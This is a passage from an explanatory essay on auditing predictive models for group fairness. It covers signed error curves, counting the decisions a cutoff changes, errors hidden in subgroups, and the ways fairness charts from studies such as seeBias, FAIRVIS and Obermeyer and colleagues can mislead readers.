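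| Minimum income | Share of each group that really earns this much | Share of A with a high enough prediction | Share of B with a high enough prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 77% | 83% | 95% |
| $65,000 | 23% | 17% | 5% |

At the higher minimum, members of A are more than three times as likely to qualify, although the groups' incomes are identical. At the lower minimum, members of B are more likely to qualify. Economists have studied this as a kind of statistical discrimination since the 1970s. Whatever the reason for the poorer predictions, people in B who earn $70,000 have a fair complaint if better information would have shown that they earn that much. The obvious remedy is to collect that information.

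A gap in signed error doesn't settle what the developers should do either. *seeBias* (Ning, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for fairness charts and applies it to a model that predicts whether people in cardiac arrest will regain circulation. In the registry data, 33% of Black patients, 45% of white patients and 59% of Asian patients regained circulation. The model gave all groups similar predictions, so it overestimated the chances of Black patients and underestimated those of Asian patients.

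Correcting the predictions would make them more accurate. But if a hospital used the score to decide how long to continue resuscitation, lower scores for Black patients could mean less treatment, even if their poorer outcomes had resulted from slower or worse care. Ning and colleagues ask whether the model should reflect the differences in outcomes or help to reduce them, and conclude that the answer requires clinical judgment.

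### Gaps that affect decisions

The largest gap between two curves may lie where it changes nobody's treatment. Suppose a lender requires a predicted income of $40,000, and the model's signed error is zero for group A at every level. These are the figures for 1,000 members of B:

| Prediction | People | Signed error | Corrected prediction | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 400 | +$6,000 | $19,000 | No |
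| $41,000 | 250 | +$2,000 | $39,000 | Yes |
| $60,000 | 275 | +$1,000 | $59,000 | No |
| $90,000 | 75 | +$15,000 | $75,000 | No |

Correcting the $15,000 error would change no decisions, while correcting the $2,000 error would change 250. With a strict cutoff c, a correction changes a decision only if c lies between the original prediction, v, and the corrected one, v − b_g(v). An auditor can therefore count the people whose decisions would change and multiply by what each decision is worth.

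When a person makes the final decision, the chance of approval usually rises gradually with the prediction. Let n_g(v) be the number of people in group g with prediction v, d(v) the share of them approved, and d′(v) the rate at which that share rises. The number of extra approvals due to the model's error is then roughly

Σ n_g(v) d′(v) b_g(v)

Suppose loan officers approve 40% of applicants with a prediction of $40,000 and 60% of those with a prediction of $50,000, an increase of two percentage points per $1,000. Overpredicting by $3,000 for 500 people in this range leads to about 500 × 0.02 × 3 = 30 extra approvals. At $90,000, where officers approve almost everyone, the increase might be only 0.1 points per $1,000. Overpredicting by $15,000 for 75 people there would lead to about one extra approval. The approximation works best for small errors, since d′(v) can change over a wide range.

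The calculation assumes that officers respond to the score in the same way for every group, which an auditor should check. In the health-care study, doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the score's bias.

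Finding out how a cutoff affects people can take some research. PATTERN's cutoff between low and medium risk determines who earns extra time credits. According to GAO, people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau of Prisons will apply any of the credits they have earned. Someone who scores one point above the cutoff and whose petition fails therefore misses the extra credits and cannot use the credits they did earn.

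An auditor who uses these weights still needs the curves. If the lender in the first example raised its minimum to $80,000, the 75 people with the largest error would begin to matter, and an auditor who had kept only the weighted total would have to start again.

### Subgroups inside a curve

A group's curve averages over everyone in the group with the same prediction, so it can hide errors for a smaller group within it. Ning and colleagues show this in their other case study, which uses the Broward County data. They trained their own model on prior offenses, age and the type of charge, without race or sex, and it overestimated the risk of Black women.

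Women make up 17% of the 3,175 Black defendants in this analysis. Suppose that at some score they make up the same share, and the model overstates their risk by ten percentage points but is right for Black men. The curve for all Black defendants would then be only 1.7 points too high, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Ning and colleagues tested the model on the same people they trained it on, so its errors for new defendants could be larger.

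More detailed categories help, but their number grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool for searching such combinations. Users can define groups themselves, or let the program cluster similar people and identify the features that distinguish each cluster. The program then shows the clusters with unusually poor results first. In an invented example, a model's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by one feature, but as low as 40% for some groups defined by a combination of features.

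Software can only suggest groups based on the categories in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also identified with another race. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

Auditors also have no natural point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. The smallest possible group is one person, who has one outcome and therefore no average to plot. An auditor can show that a model is accurate for a long list of groups, but someone can always propose another.

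### Reading the charts

There is little evidence on how well people read fairness charts. Papers that introduce these charts tend to demonstrate them on data. Cabrera and colleagues use *FAIRVIS* to look for biases in income and recidivism data. Ning and colleagues present two case studies, but no test of whether other readers draw the right conclusions. In a simple experiment, researchers could show people a pair of error curves and ask which group's incomes the model overpredicts at $60,000. Until more of them run such experiments, claims that one kind of chart is easier to understand than another are mostly guesses.

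The chart's scale is one likely source of mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues plot costs on a logarithmic axis from $1,000 to $60,000. The gap between Black and white patients is $152 at the median score and $1,482 in the top 5%, but each takes up about 1% of the chart's height. The logarithmic scale correctly shows that the gaps are similar in percentage terms, but it makes it hard to see that one is almost ten times as large in dollars. On a linear chart of errors from −$5,000 to +$5,000, the larger gap would take up about 15% of the height.

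Cropping a chart can also hide some of the most important values. Obermeyer and colleagues trimmed the vertical axis of a kidney function chart to make it easier to read, which removed the highest values for Black patients. They say so in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the lines would miss it.

Smoothing can hide a local error completely. Ning and colleagues draw calibration curves with logistic recalibration, which estimates an intercept and a slope for each group. If a model were accurate except for people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, such a curve couldn't show a bump there and would spread the error over the whole range. Plotting the bin averages on the same chart would reveal the mismatch.

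A plot that leaves out the number of people in each group makes a small group's curve look as reliable as a large one's. In the cardiac arrest study, Asian patients make up 839 of the 58,648 people in the data, so a test set of one fifth contains about 170 of them. Ten equal bins would have about 17 people each. With a recovery rate of 50%, the 95% interval for a bin would extend about 24 percentage points on each side of the estimate.

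Reference lines can mislead too. The main *seeBias* chart marks the range from 0.8 to 1.25 times the comparison group's value, based on the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. If two groups have false positive rates of 2% and 3%, their ratio falls outside this range, while the ratio for rates of 40% and 48% falls inside it, even though the second gap affects eight times as many of the people who didn't reoffend. Ning and colleagues warn against treating the range as a definitive test.

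They also express error rates as numbers of people, which may be easier to understand but can make a gap sound trivial. In both case studies, the number of people a model must flag to find one true case differs between groups by at most about one. If that number is two in one group and three in another, half of the people flagged in the first group are true cases, compared with a third in the second.
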